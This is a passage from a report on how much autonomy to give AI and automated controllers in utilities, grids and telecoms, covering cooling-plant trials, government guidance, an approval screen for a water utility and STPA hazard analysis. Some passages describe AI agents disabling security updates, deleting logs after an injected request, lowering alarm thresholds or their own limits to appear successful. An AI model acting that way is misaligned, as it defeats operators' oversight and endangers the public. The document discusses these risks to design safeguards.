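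By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators, according to Telecoms Tech News. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had stopped using human reviewers for exceptions. So the industry's most advanced systems automate routine work and pass unusual cases to staff.

Operators report benefits from automation. In Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, China Mobile credits level 4 operations centres with cutting back-office maintenance labour by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%. Indonesia's Telkomsel reduced lost wireless traffic by 12.6% in a regional trial of predictive software, but its repair times improved by only 6%. The companies reported these figures themselves, and of these measures, staffing is the easiest to change without improving service for customers.

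Figures for the whole industry conflict. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at level 3 or above overall. A study by the consultancy Accenture placed 79% of operators at level 0 or 1. If both figures were right, no operators would be at level 2, where TM Forum finds many of them. The samples and definitions presumably differ, and TM Forum has concluded that its assessment tool is too subjective.

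Executives at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, think operators exaggerate how automated they are. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), one executive describes a very large North American carrier that privately rates itself between levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet benefits if operators believe they are behind, but its claim is consistent with the Accenture figure. A government that wants to count autonomous networks would learn more from the number of validated jobs than from an operator's overall level.

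### Cooling plant

The best field evidence about learned control comes from data centre cooling, a task that resembles the example utility's. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a DeepMind system that runs cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and sends the best combination to the plant.

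Since 2016, Google had used an earlier version that only made recommendations. Operators liked the advice but found it too much work to carry out, so they asked for automation. Their request is a better argument for autonomy than most national plans offer, because the people running the plant had already seen what the software would do.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The software discards low-confidence actions, and two separate checks, one in the cloud and one at the plant, compare the chosen action with safety limits. The system also monitors for violations and stays in constant contact with the plant. If one occurs, the controls move automatically to a neutral state, and do so smoothly to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

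The reported savings in cooling energy rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, even though Google had restricted the range of settings. Google measured these savings against its own past performance, so other changes at the data centres may account for some of the gain. An earlier claim of 40% savings, from the recommendation system, drew criticism because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

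*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, much better designed trial of a similar system at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and the existing rules alternated daily for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing rules beforehand, so the savings at an ordinary building might be larger.

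The gains were smallest when the weather was hot and demand was high, because the equipment was already running near its maximum. A water company should likewise expect the controller to save the least during a heatwave, when a mistake would do the most harm.

One problem in this trial would be dangerous at a waterworks. The old rules had rarely varied their settings, so the historical data contained little about the effects of changing them. The model often learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the other readings. Its predictions looked accurate but didn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Luo and colleagues caught this by comparing the change in energy use the model predicted for chilled water half a degree warmer or colder with what engineers expected. Years of records from a plant with a steady chlorine dose would cause the same problem.

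The software had to obey 59 limits on its settings and 24 on results such as temperatures. It could guarantee that its settings stayed within their limits, but it could only predict the results, and it broke the limits on results about as often as the old rules did. Some of those limits were too tight, so the team relaxed them. Building managers can tolerate a room that is briefly too warm, but a water company can't treat its chlorine limit the same way.

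*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites further energy savings, of 14–21%, from a learned controller in a working data centre in 2025. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes the two building trials as field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. The learned controller ran each site for about 45 days, or roughly 13,000 rounds of decisions. The example utility may have only one hazardous event in 10.5 million rounds, so trials of this length can measure savings but provide almost no evidence about rare disasters.

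### From cooling to water and nuclear plants

None of these cooling trials took place at a waterworks or a nuclear plant, so applying their results there requires an analogy. The analogy works fairly well for pumps because the example utility's controller works at the same five-minute pace, electricity meters measure the savings, and the tanks give staff time to correct a poor schedule.

Chlorine is different because the controller can measure the effect of a new dose only when the water reaches a probe, and by then more water has received the same dose. If the dose was wrong and that water reaches customers, no later correction can undo the harm. The possible savings are also smaller, since the main benefit would be steadier quality and slightly lower chemical use. A supplier of such a controller should be able to name a treatment works where the software sets the dose itself, and report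 how often chlorine went outside its limits before and after the software was introduced.

Nuclear plants have relied on a very restricted kind of automatic action for decades. A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when enough of its redundant instruments show that a reading has crossed a limit, but it cannot start the reactor or raise its power. This restriction makes sense because a shut-down reactor is much safer than a running one, although it still needs cooling. Water companies have no equally good emergency action. Stopping the chlorine pumps sends out untreated water, and stopping a whole treatment works drains the tanks. A learned controller for either industry therefore needs evidence from that industry, especially about what happens when the controller hands control back.

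### What the successes have in common

The successful systems have a narrow task, a setting with few surprises, fast feedback and a simple backup. The table applies these conditions to some of these systems, then to the example utility and an agent with a broad instruction.

| System | Narrow task | Closed setting | Fast feedback | Simple backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Disconnect one piece of equipment | Mostly | Under a second | A second relay |
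| Driverless metro | Drive between stations | Fenced track | Seconds | Stop the train |
| NBN Co's agent | Fix one radio problem | Partly; weather varies | Live radio measurements | Undo the change |
| Cooling controller | Choose 12 settings (building trials) | Mostly | Minutes | Return to the old rules |
| Utility's pump schedules | Choose pump targets | Mostly | Minutes to hours | Conventional automation |
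| Utility's chlorine doses | Choose one dose per works | Partly; raw water varies | Delayed | Conventional dosing, but too late for water already sent out |
| Agent told to "keep the grid secure" | No | No | Sometimes | None for the whole task |

Successes alone cannot prove that these conditions are necessary, because companies rarely publicise pilots that they ended. The grid competition offers some contrast with cooling plants, which can go back to their old rules. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues had their software do nothing, the simulated grid survived only 152 of 764 weeks. An operator whose controller fails during an overload needs another skilled decision-maker at once. This may help explain why learned control has remained advisory in grid control rooms, although regulation and habit probably matter too.

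An automated system can sometimes do without one condition if it is strong on another. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, according to its technology chief in Fierce Network's report. A storm is not a closed setting, but the company can reverse a bad antenna adjustment. It would be reckless to give a system the same freedom over chlorine dosing, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

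Agents with broad tasks fail most of these conditions. An agent told to keep a grid secure might run studies, change generator output, reschedule maintenance and write to other companies, and no single command would reverse them all. A bad maintenance schedule might do no visible harm for months. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi et al., 2026) argues that greater autonomy requires more structure, including explicit limits, monitoring and rules for handing control back. It also points out that a written instruction to an agent is not an enforceable constraint.

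Trashchenkov's near-perfect scores suggest that agents are improving quickly, but his agents had a clear question and a program to check the answer. More skilled agents make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are no easier to reverse. NBN Co's system is also an AI agent, and it meets the conditions fairly well because the company gave it one job and a way to undo its work. The breadth of the task is therefore a bigger obstacle than the use of a language model.

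The grid competition suggests that a component too unreliable to run alone can still be useful if its proposals are checked. One conventional optimisation program completed only 70 of 764 simulated weeks on its own. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller simulates the program's proposals before acting on them, and there the same program was the most valuable part they tested. Removing it cut the number of completed weeks from 706 to 631. The program isn't a language model, but the same arrangement could work for an agent, though the check would depend on the simulation's accuracy. At the example utility, an agent could propose the night's pump schedule, and software could simulate the tanks and reject any schedule that would take one below its minimum level.

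## Deciding which functions may run without approval

A company that wants partial autonomy has to decide how much authority to give the software for each function. It can let the software act alone, let it act after a period in which staff can veto the action, limit it to recommendations, or leave the function entirely to people.

Governments have published two sets of guidance on this choice. Both are cautious, but neither specifies which of these options suits each of a utility's functions, so a company also needs its own screening procedure.

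### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 has official backing in seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies group their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff should know how models fail and be able to check their output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own eyes and ears.
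2. Consider whether AI suits the plant. Before buying it, a company should ask whether an established technology already meets the need.
3. Set up governance and assurance. The company assigns responsibilities, tests the system away from the live plant, and sets thresholds at which it will go back to non-AI systems.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes. The company keeps an inventory of its AI components, logs what they do, and plans how to bypass or replace them.

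The agencies' bluntest advice, in a table of risks under the first principle, is that AI "such as LLMs" (large language models) "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. By safety they mean preventing physical harm to people or property, and their examples of what can cause such harm include systems that deliver chemical agents. Choosing a chlorine dose is therefore a safety decision, and a language model should not make it. The advice is less clear about a controller that learned from plant data and produces only numbers. Such a controller can't invent a false account, but the agencies' general doubt about reliability still applies to it.

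The agencies advise companies to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, which stops short of a ban. They warn that when AI directly influences equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI rewrites the control logic itself, they want a person brought in if a threshold is crossed or a sensor gives a conflicting reading. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

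The worked example doesn't cover the difficult cases. In it, a fictional company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, hoping to cut downtime by 25%, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. This is little help to a water company that has to choose between automating its pumps and automating its chlorine dosing.

The guidance is also voluntary, so companies can ignore it. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, concludes that a decade of voluntary cybersecurity guidance in the United States failed to establish a common minimum of good practice across infrastructure sectors. The sectors that made the most progress tended to be those with a history of security regulation, such as electricity. A government that wants companies to follow the AI guidance will probably have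 to make parts of it compulsory.

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

The advice on AI agents is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The agencies also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

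Their examples show why permissions matter. An agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. Another agent, which installs software patches, might delete the firewall logs because a malicious insider slipped that request into an ordinary instruction. Both agents would be using access they had been given. At a waterworks, an agent whose goal is to reduce low-chlorine alarms could succeed by lowering the alarm threshold, if it had permission to change it.

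The agencies recommend that organisations classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily they could reverse it. High-impact actions need a person's approval beforehand, and designers or operators must decide which actions those are. An agent should not decide this, because it could then avoid review by treating a dangerous action as routine. Organisations should increase an agent's autonomy in steps and reduce it after failures.

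The agencies also make a weaker suggestion, which is to accept approval by several AI agents instead of a person for actions with moderate stakes. If those agents all run on the same model, they may miss the same problems, so three approvals could be little safer than one.

The agencies conclude that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. At the example utility, the cheapest pump schedule might let the tanks fall to half full before the night tariff begins, leaving half as much time to deal with a failure as full tanks would. A company that follows the agencies' advice would keep more water in the tanks and pay more for electricity.

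The May guidance covers office IT and refers readers to the December text for industrial control. It focuses on agents built on language models. A supervisory controller that produces a few setpoints every five minutes is not an agent of this kind, but it could become part of one if a supplier added a language model that decided when to run the controller and how to use its results.

### When waiting for approval is dangerous

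Requiring approval can be unsafe when events move too fast for it. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal suffered Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, and the immediate problem was excessive voltage. Grid operators can lower voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage. In Spain, staff switched the reactors by hand.

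According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, staff had disconnected shunt reactors during earlier spells of low voltage. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and manual switching was too slow to connect the rest. The first big group of power stations dropped out at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. A person could not have read, checked and approved a recommendation in those 24 seconds.

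EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, also found that the grid was less able to respond quickly because it had little automatic switching. The expert panel wants grid operators to analyse the problem in detail and consider a common European approach, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

Still, the blackout is a poor argument for AI. Manual switching was only one of many causes, and automatic equipment also did harm. As the voltage rose, protection devices disconnected generators that were helping to hold it down, and many of those devices had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to save the rest of the grid, also ran but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Faster automation helps only if it follows the right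 rule, and a simple relay can connect a reactor when the voltage crosses a threshold, without a learned model.

Nuclear regulators have divided work between operators and automatic systems in a similar way, without AI. In *Early initiation of safety systems*, its guidance for inspectors, Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) expects safety systems to keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator. In ONR's example, a "High" alarm means that a reading is drifting but still within normal limits, so an operator can correct it. A "High High" alarm means that a fault has pushed the plant outside those limits, and a safety system responds automatically.

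Power grids will need more of this fast automation. As wind, solar and batteries replace heavy spinning generators, disturbances that used to develop over seconds now develop in hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), which proposes a learned controller for such conditions. However, in *A-CPES*, a design framework for AI agents in energy systems, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) exclude agents from protection that works in milliseconds to seconds, because engineers must be able to predict and test exactly what that protection will do. They see agents as useful for decisions that take minutes to days. Dai and colleagues likewise argue that faster control requires deterministic methods that respect the grid's limits by design.

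Requiring human approval can add risk to slower decisions too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people who supervise AI often trust it more than they should. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if supervisors approve everything, the software has more autonomy than company policy states. The company would then be running an unsupervised system under safety rules written for a supervised one. Approval is therefore worth requiring only where the person has enough time, information and skill to refuse, and the company has to test whether they do.

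### Four kinds of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen match the four modes of oversight to different kinds of work, instead of choosing between full automation and having a person approve everything. A service may need to switch between modes. The last column gives the nearest of the four options for a company.

| Mode | Where they would use it | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Routine operation, and stabilising equipment faster than people can react | Act alone, behind automatic safeguards |
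| On the loop | Steady operation and predictive maintenance, with a person able to override | Act alone or after a veto period |
| In the loop | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, where errors could cause major harm | Recommend only |
| In command | Crises and large failures that require political or ethical judgement | Keep with people |

One proposal, which draws on an international standard for controlling AI systems, allows more autonomy only where people can still monitor and interrupt the system, and it can transfer control in time. It also requires people to keep authority over strategic and high-consequence decisions.

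A system is monitorable if staff can see what it is doing and whether it is working. An interruptible system needs more than a stop button, because stopping halfway may be worse than finishing or never starting. Zhang and colleagues note that a sequence of switching operations can pass through an unsafe state before ending in a safe one. If a controller is moving supply from one works to the other, interrupting it must not leave both works shut.

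Timely transfer of control is harder to reconcile with full automation, because people who are too slow to make a decision are also too slow to take it over. Control would have to pass to another machine, just as a backup relay acts when the main one fails. Sharma and Pursiainen allow for this by requiring fully automatic systems to have fallback mechanisms and safeguards. A company should therefore define "timely" by how soon harm would occur, then check whether any person could act within that time.

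### Six questions for each function

The screen starts by assuming that the software may act alone. Unfavourable answers then reduce its authority.

1. Would conventional automation do the job about as well? If so, the company uses it and the screening ends.
2. How bad is the worst action the software could credibly take? If it would be intolerable, the company narrows the software's limits until it is tolerable, or else does not let the software act alone.
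3. If the action could do serious harm, can someone undo it in time? If not, a person must be able to stop it beforehand, through a veto or by withholding approval.
4. Would anyone notice an error? If not, the software may only recommend. If staff could not check the recommendation either, people keep the function.
5. How fast must the decision be? If there is time for proper review, a person should approve any action that the earlier questions have flagged. If there are only minutes, a veto period may be better. If there are only seconds, the job belongs to a simple automatic device.
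6. Can the service run without the AI? If not, the software may only recommend until the company has built and tested a fallback.

The order saves work, because a company that can solve its problem with a timer needn't study how a neural network might fail. It also makes the company consider how severe an error would be before considering how likely it is. MITRE similarly recommends defining unacceptable consequences before deciding whether to use AI for a function. Otherwise, managers may look at a good average record and accept the risk of a rare disaster that they would have ruled out at the start.

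*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) applies the same idea to car chargers. In its design, the software may retry a lost connection by itself if its confidence is high enough, but needs a person's confirmation to end a charging session. It may never switch high voltage or override heat protection by itself, whatever its confidence. The software may also adjust "configuration parameters", a category that is too loose because it includes the safety limits in many machines.

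The worst credible action is the worst command that the software's connections and limits would allow, regardless of how the software usually behaves. If a controller can send any number to the dosing pump, the company has to consider the largest dose the pump can deliver, even if the controller has chosen sensible doses for a year.

Whether someone can undo an action in time is a matter of arithmetic:

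time to notice + time to decide + time to reverse < time until harm

Suppose a bad schedule has drained the example utility's tanks to half full, and an alarm sounds. The operator notices within 10 minutes, takes 20 minutes to decide what to do, and needs an hour to get enough pumps running. The response takes 90 minutes in total, and the tanks would last four hours even at high demand. The operator has much less time to respond to a bad chlorine reading. If water takes 20 minutes to reach the probe and 45 minutes to reach the first homes, the operator has 25 minutes to interpret the reading and shut the outlet. That is less than the 30 minutes ONR would allow before relying on a person at a nuclear plant. A water company need not meet nuclear standards, but with one operator watching two works, an automatic safeguard is clearly better.

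Only part of a function may need to run fast. *Thinking fast and slow* (2026), which sorts power-system decisions by how quickly they must be made, gives the example of car chargers that respond locally within limits set by the wider grid. Similarly, a waterworks can have a local controller adjust the chlorine level continuously while slower software sets the target.

Zhang and colleagues object to handing over work piece by piece. They divide a grid dispatcher's work into seven steps, from accepting a goal to remembering what worked, and argue that an agent is of little use unless it performs them all. They have not tested this claim in service, and NBN Co's agent suggests that one narrow job can be worth automating. Zhang and colleagues' proposal is also compatible with the screen. The agent carries out all seven steps, but the point at which a person checks its work depends on how much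 information the decision requires, how irreversible a mistake would be, and how long people have to react. For rescheduling power stations during the day, they suggest checks at selected stages, because nobody could properly review a complete new plan every 15 minutes.

### Screening the example utility's functions

The table applies the six questions to five functions at the example utility. It assumes that independent protection layers enforce the limits on tank levels and chlorine.

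| | Pump schedules | Chlorine dose within limits | Changes to those limits | Closing valves in a burst | Public boil-water notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would conventional automation do? | Yes, but at a higher electricity cost | Perhaps; the AI must show a benefit | No | Partly; firefighting can look like a burst | No |
| Worst credible action | Tanks fall to their minimum level | Dose stays at its floor or ceiling all night | Later checks no longer protect anyone | Firefighters or a hospital lose water | A false alarm, or no warning about unsafe water |
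| Can someone undo it in time? | Yes | Not after the water reaches homes | Not for water already sent out | Usually, but not during a fire | No |
| Are errors visible? | Yes, in tank levels | Yes, with a separate probe | Hardly, because alarms use the new limits | Mostly, in pressure and flow | Often only after laboratory tests |
| How fast? | Minutes to hours | Minutes | Days | Minutes | Hours |
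| Can the service run without the AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but more slowly | Yes |
| Result | Act alone | Act alone | Recommend only | Act after a veto period | Keep with people |

Pump schedules are the easiest case. If shadow mode shows a real saving, the software may set them without approval, because the worst schedule within the limits costs money and uses up some reserve, and staff have hours to correct it.

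The most doubtful result in the table is letting the software set the chlorine dose without approval. This is acceptable only if the water would remain safe with the dose at its minimum or maximum all night. The maximum is fairly easy to choose, but the minimum is not, because dirty water uses up more chlorine and a dose that is safe on a dry day may be too low after a storm. The permission must therefore lapse, and conventional dosing must take over, whenever the incoming water falls outside a stated range. A company that reads CISA's advice strictly would let the AI only recommend a new target, once or twice a shift. It might lose little, because a conventional loop can handle the corrections in between. If shadow mode shows no clear improvement in water quality, the company should not automate this function with AI.

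The software may suggest changes to its limits but must have no way of making them. If no pump schedule could keep the tanks above their minimum level during a heatwave, software able to change that minimum would lower it and find a schedule, and every screen would show normal operation. Zhang and colleagues describe this as exercising an authority that nobody granted. It is hard to detect because later checks compare the plant with the altered limit. Suggestions can still be useful because engineers sometimes set limits too tightly, as Luo and colleagues found with cooling systems. CISA recommends putting such suggestions through the company's existing process for approving changes. At this utility, that means engineers review them in the daytime, so the night operator does not have to decide on them during an alarm.

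For a burst main, a reasonable compromise is to let the software close a valve unless the operator vetoes it within ten minutes. If the main loses 100 litres a second, 60,000 litres would escape in that time, only 0.3% of the water in full tanks, and the operator could ask the fire service whether it is using a hydrant. Sharma and Pursiainen would probably require approval here, because closing a valve reconfigures the service. But a single operator may be busy at the other works, and an unanswered request for approval would let water flood streets and cellars for hours. Engineers should list the valves that the software may close in this way, leaving out any that would cut off a hospital. They should also make the valves close slowly, since a sudden stop can cause a pressure surge that bursts another pipe.

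People still decide whether to issue boil-water notices, partly because the decision depends on evidence the controller lacks, such as laboratory results and reports of illness. The controller could also fail to recommend a notice when one is needed, because a faulty probe that causes it to set too low a dose will also make the water appear safe. The operator should get the raw readings and any alarms directly, and decide with the health authorities.

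Functions also need to be screened together, because they can interact. Faster pumping gives chlorine less time to kill germs before the water reaches the first homes, so a pump schedule and a chlorine dose could each be within their limits and still be unsafe together. Zhang and colleagues recommend authorising an agent's combination of tools, rather than each tool on a list. The utility can apply this to its controller by running the screen again for pumping and dosing together, with the fastest pumping and lowest dose the limits allow.

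## Finding out how an automated service can fail

A company that answers the six questions learns how bad a controller's worst action could be. It still has to work out what could cause the controller to take that action, which engineers call hazard analysis.

The traditional way to find out how a system can fail is to divide it into parts, estimate how often each part breaks, and combine the results. This suits pumps and valves, but it misses accidents in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that covers those accidents too. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for those sensors, but nobody had put it in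 the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. An analyst can therefore study a learned controller without knowing how the model inside it works. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI models. The controllers in its analysis may be people, teams, ordinary programs or AI agents.

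### Drawing the chlorine loop

The method has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who controls what, look for unsafe commands, and ask why anyone or anything would give such a command.

For chlorine at the example utility, the losses are illness from germs and injury from too much chlorine. The hazards are water leaving the works with too little or too much chlorine. A storm upstream is not a hazard in this sense, because the company controls only what it sends out.

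The second step produces a diagram of commands and feedback, which also fits in a table:

| Controller | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Floor and ceiling for the dose | Logs, laboratory results |
| AI supervisory controller | New dose every five minutes | Chlorine probe, flow, cloudiness of the incoming water |
| Local controller | Speed of the dosing pump | Pump speed, flow |
| Night operator | Switch to conventional automation or hand control | Screens and alarms, fed by the same probe |
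| Supplier | Software updates | Performance data from the utility |

Two weaknesses are already clear. A faulty probe would give both the AI controller and the operator a wrong reading, and nobody on the night shift gets readings from customers' taps, even though chlorine keeps decaying in the pipes. The supplier belongs in the table because its updates can change the dose as much as a new limit can.

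### Four kinds of unsafe command

Whether a command is safe depends on the context. A safe chlorine dose, for example, depends on the weather. For each command, analysts therefore look for the conditions in which the controller would cause a hazard by not giving it, giving it wrongly, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon.

| Kind | Example | Possible cause | What would reveal it |
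|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The dose stays the same as storm water arrives | The training data contained no storm of that size | Incoming water outside the range in the training data |
| Given wrongly | The dose falls although the water needs more | The probe has drifted and reads too high | Hand samples; falling chlorine use |
| Wrong time | The dose rises after the dirty water has passed | An update averages readings over 30 minutes, up from five | A replay of last year's storms on the new version |
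| Stopped too soon | Extra dosing ends while dirty water is still arriving | The objective rewards saving chlorine | A comparison of the dose with the incoming water |

The last kind also includes commands that go on too long, such as extra dosing that continues after the river has cleared. Analysts repeat the exercise for every command in the loop, including the operator's. For example, switching to hand control is unsafe if the operator does it at both works at once and cannot watch either properly.

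### Tracing the commands to their causes

The final step needs the most knowledge of the plant. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives a checklist of causes, including inaccurate sensors, delayed feedback, equipment that changes over time, conflicting commands, and flawed changes to the controller.

Drift in a probe is dangerous because the controller keeps the reading on target while the true level changes. Suppose the controller adjusts the dose to keep the probe's reading at 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the probe's error grows by 0.02 milligrams per litre each week, so that it reads too high. After ten weeks the screen still shows 0.5, but the water contains only 0.3. If the water uses up 1 milligram per litre before it reaches the probe, the dose has fallen from 1.5 milligrams per litre to 1.3. That may still be above the minimum the engineers set, in which case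 no protection layer reacts. The best clue is the amount of chlorine taken from the storeroom, which at a works treating 20 million litres a day would have fallen from 30 kilograms a day to 26. A second probe would help only if it did not drift in the same way, and two probes of the same make that staff clean on the same day might drift together.

Delayed feedback can cause harm even when no component is faulty. The probe registers a new dose after 20 minutes, so engineers design the controller to wait that long before correcting again. One night the pump schedule halves the flow, and the water takes 40 minutes to reach the probe. The controller raises the dose, waits 20 minutes, finds no change and raises it again, which doubles the correction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes this type of case, in which every component works properly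 but the conditions make a command unsafe. An analyst who studied dosing without also studying pumping would miss this hazard.

A wrong objective is harder to find because the controller's scores look good. If the supplier trained it to hold the probe's reading steady with as little chlorine as possible, it will end extra dosing as soon as the reading recovers, because its objective doesn't reward keeping a reserve for homes at the far end of the pipes. Better training wouldn't fix this, since it would only make the controller better at meeting the same objective.

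The operator's commands can also conflict with the AI controller's. If the operator raises the chlorine dose by hand while the controller is still connected, the controller may treat the increase as an error and reverse it at its next adjustment. The company should therefore make sure that switching to manual control also disconnects the AI.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to help. Companies that buy the same controller could share much of the analysis, but each would have to redo the parts that depend on its own pipes and staff. STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as metal parts do, so failure rates for them mean little. Because the example utility's safety target is a rate, STPA cannot show that the company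 meets it, though it can identify which events count towards it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards to match the AI model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. If the model outgrows them, the company must improve the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. A utility should therefore repeat its analysis when it lets a controller act instead of only recommending actions, and when the supplier replaces the model.

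### How a fault spreads through a service

A drifting probe harms the customers of one treatment works, but some faults stop a whole service. These usually spread in one of a few ways, and an incident can involve more than one.

Unfamiliar conditions affect every copy of a system at once. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Cars parked on the region's ferries do exactly that, so the device disabled them, and the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

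In a cascade, one service fails because it depends on another that has already failed. Water pumps need electricity, power stations need cooling water, and the crews who repair both need telephones. In a common-cause failure, several services fail together when they lose a model, supplier or data centre that they all share.

Automated systems can also react to one another. Suppose 100 water companies each have pumps that draw 2.5 megawatts, and their controllers all respond to the same electricity price. When the price falls, the controllers start the pumps, adding 250 megawatts of demand within five minutes. This raises the price, the controllers stop the pumps, and the cycle begins again. Each controller saves its company money, and no company can see the pattern in its own data.

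### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls, and nobody notices |
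| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm or log of it |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and its programs move automatically to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too, because the alarm program arrived still stalled |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it, but the alarms stay frozen |
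| 15:42 | Computer staff hear of the alarm problem; they and the operators later decide against a full restart |
| 16:05:57 | A relay disconnects another major line, and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have stopped |

The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Most of the control system was still collecting correct measurements, so they could have checked the grid screen by screen if they had known that the alarms had failed. When callers from other companies described problems, the operators discounted the reports because they didn't match what their own screens showed. The computer staff received automatic pages about the failed servers but did not tell the control room.

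Relays then spread the damage. The line that disconnected at 16:05:57 was carrying far too much power at low voltage. That type of relay registers this condition as a distant fault, so it disconnected the line as designed, even though there was no short circuit. Many other relays made the same error over the next few minutes. In STPA's terms, their command to disconnect was unsafe in a context that their settings did not allow for.

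No AI was involved. Poor tree-cutting, not the alarm failure, was largely to blame for the loss of the first lines, but the alarm failure took away most of the time the operators had to respond. The example utility's night operator must therefore be able to tell a quiet plant from a dead alarm. A signal that changes every minute, with a separate device that sounds a buzzer if the signal stops, would make this possible. The utility should also check that a backup starts from a clean state, because FirstEnergy's backup inherited the fault from the system it replaced.

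### The flight plan that stopped two computers

On 28 August 2023, Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, lost the ability to process flight plans automatically. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that one valid plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, had stopped the main system and its backup within about 20 seconds.

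The software had to find where the flight would leave British airspace. A European system had added extra waypoints to the route, and the software would accept an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates and then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was in the original plan, but there it meant Devils Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry. It treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that no false information would reach the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself.

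Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a busy hour before the failure. The bad plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so each restart failed. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. More than four hours passed before anyone asked the manufacturer for help, and its engineers then found the answer in about 30 minutes. The failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but there were no reports of safety incidents as a direct result.

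The software used fixed rules, with no AI. NATS had specified that it must cope with duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed part of that logic in the code. The two computers were in separate rooms with separate power supplies, which protected them against fire and broken hardware, but both ran the same software, so the backup offered no protection against a bad input.

The system had processed more than 15 million plans before this one. The example utility's controller would need over 140 years to make that many rounds of decisions, so a similar defect might never appear at a single company. If 100 companies ran the same controller, they would make 15 million rounds in about 17 months. A country that standardises on one product will encounter that product's rare faults sooner, and every company using the product will have them.

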